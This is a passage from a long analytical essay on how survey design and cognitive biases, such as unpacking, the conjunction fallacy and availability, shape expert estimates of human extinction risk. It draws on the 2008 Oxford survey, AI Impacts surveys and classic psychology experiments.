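The 17.58% includes extinction by nuclear war twice, once in its own row and once under all wars. Removing the duplicate lowers the sum to 16.58%, which leaves 2.42 points for unlisted causes.

Nanotech weapons are harder to place. Their median for extinction is 5%, higher than the 4% for all wars, but their medians for the other two outcomes are lower, at 25% against 98% for a million deaths and 10% against 30% for a billion. If the same people answered both extinction questions, at least one of them must have rated nanotech weapons above war, because otherwise the nanotech median could not have been higher.

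That would be a mistake only if every use of such a weapon counted as war. A terrorist group might release one, or a government might turn one on its own citizens. Someone whose estimates matched both medians would have to believe that at least one of the five percentage points for nanotech weapons comes from uses outside war, which isn't absurd. But unpacking could produce the same pattern. "All wars, including civil wars" probably brings to mind the wars people have read about, and none of those came close to killing everyone. When estimating that row, a respondent might easily forget the futuristic war they had just imagined for another. The published medians fit either explanation.

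The reading also affects how much risk is left for other causes. If nuclear weapons account for one of the four percentage points for war and nanotech weapons for the other three, the eight causes cover 13.58%, and 5.42 points remain. The same nine medians can therefore leave from 1.4 to more than 5 points for causes the form omitted, depending on what respondents counted as war.

### Which way the errors should run

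Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend their list to include all the biggest risks, and invited respondents to add their own. Several people suggested a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, shortages of resources, or "other risks", including unknowable ones. Further suggestions included asteroids, electromagnetic pulses, genocide, physics experiments, and organisms brought back by space probes.

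Some of these don't belong in a total for extinction. A totalitarian world government could last for thousands of years without killing everyone. Two other suggestions, bad crisis management and declining quality assurance, would worsen other disasters rather than be disasters themselves. But climate change, asteroids, physics experiments and the unknown causes all have to fit into the few points that remain.

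Respondents who made these suggestions had noticed that something was missing, which many of the students with the shortened car diagrams apparently had not. But they may not have allowed for it in their totals, since they may have written those down before they reached the invitation to add risks. Sandberg and Bostrom give no probabilities for the suggestions and do not say whether the people who made them gave higher totals.

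The experiments on unpacking suggest that respondents gave too much probability to causes with their own row, at least compared with causes that had none. Nanotechnology and pandemics each had two rows, and climate change had none. Respondents who judged climate change a serious danger could include it only in their estimate of the total.

It is less clear how much the listed causes were inflated. Support theory predicts inflation when a question names one possibility and lumps several others together. In the Oxford rows, the alternative to extinction by AI was mainly survival, which respondents may have seen as a single possibility. The Toronto medical students had a similar pair of outcomes, death in hospital or survival, and their estimates for the two added up to 99%.

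Respondents may also be pulled towards equal shares. Each row offers two outcomes, extinction or no extinction, so the pull is towards 50%. In the model from the previous section, a respondent who thinks a cause is impossible but feels a 10% pull will answer 5%, which was the median for both AI and nanotech weapons. The pull can't have been that strong in every row, though. The median for nuclear terrorism was 0.03%, which allows a pull of at most 0.06%. Since the pull weakens with knowledge, it could be large for nanotechnology and negligible for terrorism. If so, some of the difference between the top and bottom of the table reflects how unfamiliar the dangers were.

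The direction of the effect on the total depends on where the total appeared on the form. Respondents who estimated it first had no risks spelled out for them and probably gave a lower figure than they would have given at the end. Those who estimated it last had just considered eight ways humanity could die out, which should have raised their estimates, but they had not been reminded of climate change or asteroids. If the total did come last, the 19% is therefore probably higher than respondents would have given without a list, and probably lower than they would have given after a longer one.

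### One path cut into many steps

A list of causes names several ways extinction could happen. An analyst can also divide one of these ways into steps that must all happen. For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, somebody must make a dangerous pathogen, it must get out, it must spread everywhere, and every attempt to contain it must fail. The probability of the whole path is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, *given that all the earlier steps have happened*.

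Adding a step to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because *A* and *B* together cannot be more likely than *B* alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that professional forecasters break this rule, known as the conjunction rule. In July 1982 they recruited 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability of both that and a Russian invasion of Poland.

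The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. These are geometric means, which suit small probabilities because they average the answers by ratio. The forecast that included an invasion was more than three times as high, although it excluded every breakdown in relations with another cause. The same forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to such a fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

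Mentioning an invasion probably raised people's estimates by giving them a reason why the two governments would break off relations, which few could think of on their own. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people's answers drifted towards the probability of a break *given* an invasion. This error, the conjunction fallacy, is closely related to unpacking. A specific route to an event can seem more likely than the event itself if people would not have thought of that route unaided.

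The format of the question affects the answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked for the number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, 25% did. That share fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

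Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a similar result with money. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. Students offered cover for the flight home would pay $17.19 on average. The average was $13.90 for both flights and only $7.44 for the entire trip, although the policy for the entire trip included everything the other two covered. This is weaker evidence than the Istanbul figures, because what people will pay is not a probability, but the most specific threat again had the greatest effect.

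People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, all seven will occur only 48% of the time. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, argued that forecasts of extinction are like the second case, since any of several causes would be enough. On this argument, someone asked only for the overall chance of extinction will probably give too low an estimate.

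Yudkowsky later worried that some people were overapplying this lesson. They divide an event into many required steps, multiply the probabilities, and conclude that the event is nearly impossible. He first called this an "unpacking fallacy" or "conjunction fallacy fallacy". *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver, a statistician who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and assigned Trump a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method would have put Trump's chance of passing the other two at 25%, while it was 74% on prediction markets.

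Yudkowsky identifies several errors that can produce such a result. People forget that a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, so they set the later probabilities too low. They also avoid extreme answers. If the right probability for each of eight steps is 90%, the whole path has a 43% chance, but someone who writes 80% each time will get 17%. Finally, they overlook other paths to the same outcome. If an engineered pandemic could begin in five independent ways, each with a 2% chance, an analyst who considers only one of them will report 2% even after multiplying the probabilities of its steps correctly, when the right answer is nearly 10%.

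Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he could see only one realistic path to revival. He accepted that people find it hard to imagine having already been surprised several times. His first version had also included so many "other" ways to fail that they came to a 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced. But he defended the method because it makes people think about steps they would otherwise skip, and because businesses use it to predict, with fair success, how many website visitors will become customers.

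I doubt either man's examples are decisive, because one surprising nomination is weak evidence about a method, and extinction happens at most once, whereas website visitors arrive in thousands.

The two complaints are compatible. People tend to overestimate the probability of a story when they hear it whole and underestimate it when they multiply cautious estimates for each step. Dividing the story into steps is also a form of unpacking. Because every step must succeed for the disaster to happen, listing the steps spells out the ways it could fail to happen, just as listing causes spells out the ways it could happen.

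Long lists of causes have a matching weakness, which a forum writer called TFD describes in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If people slightly overestimate the probability of each of many routes to an event, the sum can become very large. Someone who never gives an estimate below 1%, for example, will give twenty far-fetched causes a combined probability of at least 20%. The Oxford respondents were evidently willing to go lower, since two of their medians were below 0.1%.

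### Totals and parts in later surveys

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives some of the superforecasters' medians for separate causes: 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. These add up to 0.46%, less than half of the superforecasters' 1% total. At Oxford, the listed causes came to 93% of the total.

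If naming a cause always inflated its estimate, the superforecasters' estimates for individual causes should have added up to a much larger share of their total. They may have assigned much of the total to other causes, or many of them may have rounded a total of 0.6% or 0.7% up to 1%. They also had months to notice inconsistencies, unlike people filling in a form between lectures. The comparison is rough, since the lists differ and the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total, but it gives no sign of the large excess that the physicians showed.

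A better method is to compare each person's own answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did this for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave 10% to such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 15% to one from any cause. The Institute also divided each expert's AI estimate by their estimate for any cause, and the median share was 67%. Anyone whose share exceeds 100% has contradicted themselves, so this calculation can catch errors that don't show up in the medians. Sandberg and Bostrom could have done the same with the original Oxford forms.

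### Three wordings of one question

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has come closer to a real experiment. It randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction, according to its *FAQ*. The general version asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another adds a 100-year limit. The third asks how likely the same outcome is to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI systems.

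*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The general version of its question about extinction caused by AI drew a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts reports that one version drew a median of 10%, and its discussion implies that the version with the time limit drew 5%, so the 10% appears to belong to the version about losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet this narrower question seems to have drawn a median twice as high as the broader one, as in the example of the invasion of Poland.

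The equal medians for 100 years and for all time are easier to defend. They make sense if nearly all the danger falls within the next century, and one commenter on the *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* thought it far-fetched that much of the danger would come later.

The doubling may also exaggerate how much the answers differed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people in the middle change their answers. AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% for the general question, double the 2023 figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the combined median would have dropped below 10% if two in every hundred had answered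 below 10% instead.

Portfolio gives no separate medians for the narrower versions in that edition, but the mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for all three versions together. If about half the respondents got the general version, as in 2023, the other two must have averaged about 18.1%. Adding a time limit or a specific cause therefore made almost no difference on average, although one narrower version could have been higher and the other lower.

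Another pair of questions in the same survey produced a far larger gap. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are not sure why they are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and wording may partly explain the gap.

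### How to measure the effect

None of these surveys compares a bare total with a total that follows a list. A split-ballot experiment could do that with four randomly chosen groups:

| Group | What the form asks for |
|---|---|
| A | Extinction from any cause, and nothing else |
| B | The eight Oxford causes, "all other causes", then the total |
| C | Four of the eight causes, "all other causes", then the total |
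| D | The eight causes, climate change, asteroids and physics experiments, "all other causes", then the total |

The difference between the totals in A and B would measure how much the list raises the total. In C, the probability of the four missing rows should move to "all other causes", as it should have moved to "all other problems" in the car experiment, and a comparison with B would show how much of it respondents leave out. Group D would show whether the risks that respondents added in 2008 raise the total or only take probability from the other rows. A fifth group could read about ways humanity might survive a disaster before giving a total, to see whether that lowers it.

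The experiment would need more people than a small conference can provide. If answers typically differ from the median by a factor of ten in either direction, each group needs about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Four groups would need about 700 people, fewer than half of the 1,489 researchers who answered AI Impacts' extinction questions in December 2024.

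## The availability heuristic and events that have never happened

Sandberg and Bostrom also suspected that the availability heuristic had affected the Oxford answers. Psychologists have mostly studied this heuristic with things people have encountered many times, such as words, names and causes of death. Human extinction has never happened, so those results don't apply directly to estimates of extinction risk.

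### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. For example, someone may judge how common divorce is in their town by thinking of the couples they know. This usually works, because people encounter common things more often and so remember them more easily. It misleads them when examples are easy to remember for some other reason, such as fame or drama.

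In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Another 86 people wrote down all the names they could remember. On average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

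People can sense how easily they could recall something without actually recalling it. In another experiment, people had seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across 16 such problems, the average guess closely tracked the average number of words that people produced when they tried (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). A respondent who answers a survey question in a few seconds could therefore still be using the heuristic.

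Ease of recall and the number of examples recalled usually go together, but they can differ. In the famous-names experiment, people recalled the famous names more easily and also recalled more of them, so the experiment can't show which of the two they relied on. Suppose a questionnaire instead asks people to write down ten ways humanity could die out and then to estimate the chance of extinction. The first few ways come quickly, but the last few are hard to think of. Someone who judges by the length of the list will raise their estimate, while someone who judges by ease may lower it, reasoning that ten ways should be easier to find if extinction were likely.

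Extinction poses a bigger difficulty because people have to imagine it instead of remembering it. All the problems in Tversky and Kahneman's ten experiments had correct answers that somebody could count or calculate. They offered only untested suggestions about how people judge events that seem unlike anything in the past. They thought people would make up a story that leads from the present to the event, and judge the event likely if the story came easily and seemed plausible. If no story came to mind, people would think the event nearly impossible. They said, for example, that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while. They also expected people to imagine only simple stories, in which one thing changes and everything else stays the same, and to have trouble thinking of a second story once they had a compelling first one.

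### Forty-one causes of death

Causes of death make a good test because governments record how many people die from each. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) listed 41, from botulism to heart disease. In their first experiment, 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, compared 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they chose the cause they thought killed more Americans and estimated how many times more.

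In a later experiment, 74 people recruited through the campus newspaper estimated the number of deaths a year from each cause. As a starting point, the researchers told some of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the results, given as geometric means, after the researchers dropped four people with extreme answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by people told about car accidents | Estimate by people told about electrocution |
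|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

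People had a rough idea of which causes of death were common and which were rare, but their estimates were much too close together. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, and the group given the car figure put the ratio at about 68. That group mostly overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones. In the other group, the change came at about 250 deaths a year.

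Availability may partly explain why the estimates for common and rare causes of death were too similar. People can think of three or four examples of almost any cause, and if they judge by the number of examples, their estimates will be close together. Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought that people had started from the one figure they knew and moved too little from it. The group given 50,000 as its starting figure made higher estimates than the group given a lower one for 34 of the 41 causes. Some of the similarity could also come from people sensibly guessing a middling number for a cause they know almost nothing about, such as botulism.

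The errors for particular causes are better evidence for availability. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, yet the group given the car figure thought tornadoes killed about five times as many. Both groups thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed 15 times as many. Floods, tornadoes, homicide and cancer were among the causes that people overestimated compared with others of similar frequency. Asthma, diabetes, stroke and tuberculosis, which kill people one at a time and rarely make the news, were among those they underestimated.

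"Overestimated" here means overestimated relative to other causes of death. People put homicide deaths at less than half the true figure and diabetes deaths at about an eighteenth, so they judged homicide to be four times as deadly as diabetes when it was only half as deadly. If the same thing happened at Oxford, the estimate for a vivid danger could be too high relative to the estimate for a dull one even though both were too low.

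Finally, the researchers tried to reduce the errors by warning 30 students that causes of death which are easy to imagine, easy to remember or often in the news tend to seem more common than they are. They asked the students not to let this influence them. Another 22 students received no warning. On 31 pairs of causes, the warned students had the highest share of correct answers on 10, the unwarned students on 12, and the students from the original experiment on 9. The researchers then showed new groups some of the worst answers from the original experiment and asked for better ones. On average, 54% of those who had read an explanation of the bias with worked examples moved closer to the truth, compared with 52% of those who had not.

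These groups were small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But a warning might fail because knowing that dramatic causes seem more common than they are doesn't tell people how much to lower their estimates. Lowering an estimate for tornadoes also doesn't tell someone the figure for diabetes if they have never seen it.

### Newspapers

Lichtenstein and colleagues also went through the local newspaper for alternate months of 1975, a total of 184 days. It mentioned 36 deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning. It mentioned 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more people than homicide. It mentioned no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer.

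Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 by studying two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. According to Slovic and colleagues, disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide, and those articles were more than twice as long. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates. When Combs and Slovic held the true frequency constant, which removes the agreement that arises because common causes tend to get both more coverage and higher estimates, the correlations were 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

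These correlations are very strong, but they don't show that newspapers caused the errors. Editors may print what their readers already find important. Editors and readers may also both be drawn to violence and sudden death, in which case people would overestimate homicide even if they never read a newspaper. The people who gave the estimates lived in Oregon, and few of them can have been reading an East Coast paper, yet both papers' coverage matched their answers about equally well. Something other than reading one particular paper must have produced the match, possibly national news, films, or a shared taste for drama.

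To show that coverage affects estimates, researchers would have to control what people read. They could give randomly chosen groups different sets of articles for a month, with the same statistics in each set, and then ask for estimates.

### What is known about experts

The people in these experiments were not experts on mortality. An epidemiologist would have estimated deaths from diabetes far more accurately, because they know the figure or can look it up. Experts are more likely to rely on availability when nobody has a figure, and there is little direct evidence about how well they estimate in those cases.

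Tversky and Kahneman mention a study of six editors of a student publication, who judged pairs of letters taken from their own writing. All six tended to think that the letters came from the beginnings of words. For instance, they thought more words began with "re" than ended with it, when the reverse was true. Words that begin with "re" are easier to think of, and working with words every day had not prevented the mistake. In the causes-of-death study, the League members, whom the researchers regarded as some of the best-informed people in town, chose the deadlier cause 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the students. The League members were not reliably better than the students at saying how much deadlier it was.

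Most of what Slovic and colleagues say about experts concerns overconfidence rather than availability. They describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would have missed about once in 128 times. The result shows that experts can be overconfident, but it doesn't show that availability caused their errors.

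What experts remember may also affect survey results. Someone who studies nuclear accidents knows dozens of near misses that other people have never heard of, and these are real evidence that should influence their estimate. But they probably know much less about the years in which nothing went wrong, because nobody writes reports about those.

### Two arguments about extinction

Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He relied on studies of people living on flood plains, whom the geographer Robert Kates described in 1962 as "very much prisoners of their experience". The largest flood they had recently seen seemed to set a limit on the losses they worried about, and they had trouble imagining a worse one. Slovic and colleagues add that Americans buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then less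 and less as they forget it.

Flood defences can make this worse. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 book by Ian Burton and colleagues which reports that dams and levees (river embankments) make floods rarer but also make people careless. Suppose a town has a flood every year that does $1 million of damage. It builds a levee that stops the floods, and people build houses and shops by the river. Twenty years later the river overflows the levee and does $50 million of damage. Averaged over those twenty years, the town's annual loss has risen from $1 million to $2.5 million. Until the levee overflowed, nothing anyone could remember would have suggested that the danger was growing.

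Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, review experiments in which people learn the odds of gambles by trying them and seeing what happens. Here too, people tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. One reason may be that many of them never see the rare event. If it happens 1% of the time, someone who tries the gamble 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it.

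The availability heuristic could also lead people who think about extinction a lot to overestimate its probability. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that continued preoccupation with an outcome may make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. They were thinking of lotteries and plane crashes, but the description also fits a researcher who studies extinction every day. Maier and colleagues also cite studies in which people gave too much weight to extreme outcomes, possibly because such outcomes come to mind easily.

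Even reassurance can have this effect. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who explains why it is safe to bury nuclear waste in salt. He goes through every way the radioactivity might get out and shows that each is improbable, and the audience goes home thinking about how many ways there are. Scientists had a similar experience in the 1970s after they publicly raised the remote risk that recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, might release dangerous new ones. The most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical. Leading researchers soon regretted having brought the subject up. (This is an anecdote, and people may have had good reasons to worry about a new technology. It also resembles unpacking.)

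The two arguments lead to different predictions. If people judge risk only from experience, they should do reasonably well on disasters of a size they remember and underestimate the risk of much larger ones. The error should be greatest for dangers with a long history of smaller disasters, such as floods, wars and natural diseases. If vivid scenarios inflate estimates, the dangers with the most vivid stories should get the highest estimates, and a person's estimate should rise as they spend more time on the subject, even when they learn nothing new.

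The availability heuristic could lead people to either underestimate or overestimate catastrophic risk. A shopkeeper who never thinks about extinction could underestimate its probability, while a philosopher who writes about it every day could overestimate it. One person could also make both mistakes about different dangers, if they have read several novels about machines that take over and none about crop disease.

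The availability heuristic can't be used to determine whether estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low. It doesn't specify what estimate should follow from how easily someone can imagine an event, or what the correct estimate is. In the causes-of-death study, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes and underestimated deaths from diabetes, but the researchers knew this only because they had death records. There are no such records for extinction. People can imagine extinction in detail without having seen it, but they can imagine life going on as usual even more easily. Nobody has measured how much each of these affects a typical expert's estimate.

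### What the Oxford respondents had just heard

The lecture topics at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) may have been fresh in the respondents' minds. Every cause in the survey except war in general had its own lecture.

| Cause in the survey | Lecturer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | John Oxford | Saturday, 2.10 pm |
| Engineered pandemics | Ali Nouri | Saturday, 3.05 pm |
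| Nuclear war | Joseph Cirincione | Saturday, 4.00 pm |
| Nuclear terrorism | William Potter and Gary Ackerman | Saturday, 5.00 pm |
| Superintelligent AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Sunday, 10.25 am |
| Nanotech weapons and accidents | Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix | Sunday, 11.35 am |

A lecture on a risk was not enough to produce a high estimate, since nuclear terrorism had one and got the lowest extinction median. The timing of the lectures may have mattered more. AI and nanotech weapons, which shared the highest median, were the subjects of consecutive lectures on the last morning, a Sunday. If respondents filled in the form that afternoon, they had heard about these two dangers a few hours earlier and about the others the day before.

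But the programme has no slot for the survey, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not say when during the conference they ran it. If they handed out the forms on Friday, nobody had yet heard any of these lectures, so recency can't explain the result. Respondents may also have taken the forms away and filled them in at different times. Even if everyone answered on Sunday afternoon, the lectures might have raised the estimates by giving people good reasons they had not known.

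Some respondents may have heard about the bias. On the Friday, James Hughes lectured on the biases of people who expect the end of the world, including excessive pessimism and fatalism. The evening before, the organisers had launched the book that contains Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases. Given what happened to the warned students in Oregon, there is little reason to think this protected anyone.

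### An audience before and after a talk

An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 gives some idea of how far a talk can move people's estimates. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for about another 13. Soares and Kestin describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

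Before and after the event, people answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction, with the added assumption that AI companies went largely unhindered, by choosing one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both times. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

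The change depended on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Either persuasion or availability could explain this result. Newcomers heard most of the arguments for the first time, while experts had already taken them into account. But newcomers who had never pictured how AI might kill everyone could also picture it easily an hour later, while experts had been able to for years. People also became more confident on average, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of updated beliefs, though a story that comes easily to mind might make people more confident too.

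The changes could have other causes. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel that they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, and no comparison group answered the question twice without hearing the talk.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to different talks. One group could hear the arguments in abstract terms, another could hear the same arguments with a detailed story of how the disaster unfolds, and a third could hear only the story, written to give no reason to think the disaster likely. If the story alone raised estimates, that would be evidence of availability. The researchers should also ask everyone for a new estimate three months later. If the rise came from a vivid picture, it should fade as the picture does, as seems to happen with earthquake insurance. People also forget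 arguments, but they would be more likely to remember the conclusion they had drawn.

Subtracting six points from the Oxford figures would be a mistake, because the Harvard audience began with estimates around 50%, while the Oxford median for extinction by AI was 5%. The Harvard results do suggest that it matters whether people fill in a form before or after the lectures, and conference organisers could easily record which.

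### Two kinds of pandemic

The Oxford respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 2% for engineered pandemics and 0.05% for natural ones, a ratio of 40. At a million deaths the order was reversed, with medians of 30% for engineered pandemics and 60% for natural ones. This reversal is evidence against a simple availability explanation, in which people give engineered pandemics higher estimates because laboratory-made plagues are familiar from films. That effect should have inflated the estimates for engineered pandemics at every level of harm.

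Kates's findings fit better. People know about many natural pandemics, and humanity has survived all of them. The 1918 influenza, the subject of John Oxford's lecture, killed about 50 million people. Respondents may have treated it as roughly the worst that nature can do, as people by a river treat the largest flood they remember. They had no such case to limit their estimates for engineered pandemics, because none had ever happened. This would explain why they rated natural pandemics as more likely than engineered ones to kill a million people, but far less likely to cause extinction.

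A real difference between natural and engineered diseases would do the same. In his abstract for the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, Ali Nouri wrote that scientists could now build viruses from scratch and had already done so with the 1918 flu strain. Others had made tuberculosis more resistant to antibiotics, or altered viruses so that they could escape the body's natural defences. Small groups, and even individuals, were gaining access to such tools, though Nouri also argued that new safeguards could keep the danger down. Nothing in the way a natural disease spreads from host to host favours killing everyone, whereas somebody who designs a disease can aim to do so.

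History also supports a low figure for natural pandemics. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disease had a 0.05% chance of wiping out humanity in every 92 years, the time from the survey to 2100, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 34%. At 2%, it would be less than one in a billion billion. The calculation is only a rough guide, because people now travel faster and live closer together but also have vaccines. Still, a careful, unbiased respondent could use it to rule out 2% for natural pandemics but not for engineered ones, which have no such history.

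This calculation relies on evidence that only survivors can collect, which makes the evidence one-sided. Suppose a thousand planets had people on them, and disease had wiped out the people on all but ten. Anyone who looked back at their own planet's history would have to live on one of those ten, and would find an unbroken record of survival however dangerous disease really was. This is called an *observer selection effect*. Maier and colleagues make a similar point about personal experience, since anyone who is thinking about the chance of extinction is alive and has never been through one. A person with perfect memory and sound judgment could avoid the availability heuristic, but would still have only the survivors' records to work from. How far this should weaken the argument from 200,000 years of survival is therefore a question about evidence, not psychology. The effect matters for the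 0.05% figure, but hardly at all for the 60% chance of a million deaths, because a pandemic of that size would leave plenty of people to record it.

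## Optimism, pessimism and who answers the survey

Sandberg and Bostrom ended their list of errors with "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". They did not define either word, and people use both to mean several things, not all of which are errors.

### Four kinds of optimism

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 0.1% may have a cheerful temperament and expect most things to turn out well. They may think that bad things mostly happen to other people. They may be thinking wishfully, judging extinction unlikely because they don't want it to happen. Or they may have good reasons for a low figure. A pessimist's high estimate can have four corresponding explanations.

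| | Optimism | Pessimism | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Expects most things to go well | Expects most things to go badly | The person's answers lean the same way on unrelated questions |
| Comparison | "It is less likely to happen to me than to others" | "It is more likely to happen to me" | The person's own risk differs from the one they state |
| Motive | Judges a disaster unlikely because it would be terrible | Judges it likely out of fear, or to make others take it seriously | The answer changes when the person's hopes or interests change |
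| Evidence | Has good reasons for a low estimate | Has good reasons for a high estimate | A long record of accurate forecasts on similar questions |

People in the bottom row have made no mistake, but nobody can identify them from a completed form, because an answer of 0.1% looks the same whatever the reason for it.

Temperament has little effect on the median estimate when optimists and pessimists are about equally common and equally extreme, because their errors roughly cancel. It biases the median when most respondents lean the same way, so its effect depends on who answers the survey.

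The same person can have motives that push their estimate up and motives that push it down. A researcher who studies engineered diseases doesn't want a pandemic, which might lower their estimate. But they may also want the danger to get more attention, as Sandberg warned, which might raise it.

### Personal risks

Most psychological research on optimism concerns people's own lives. In Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students estimated how much their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. If everyone in a class judged correctly, the differences would average zero, so psychologists took such results as evidence that people are too optimistic about their own futures.

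Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, showed that people with no bias can produce results that look like optimism. Suppose 5 out of 100 students will get a disease, and each student knows whether they will. Ninety-five students correctly say their risk is 0%, which is 5 percentage points below the average, and five correctly say theirs is 100%, which is 95 points above it. These differences cancel out exactly. But suppose the researchers instead offer a scale from −3, "much less likely than average", to +3, "much more likely". If the 95 students choose −1 and the five choose +3, the class average is −0.8, which looks like optimism even though every student is right.

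Small samples add to the problem. If a misfortune happens to 1% of people, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them and only a 26% chance of including more than one. Such samples will therefore include too few high-risk people more often than too many.

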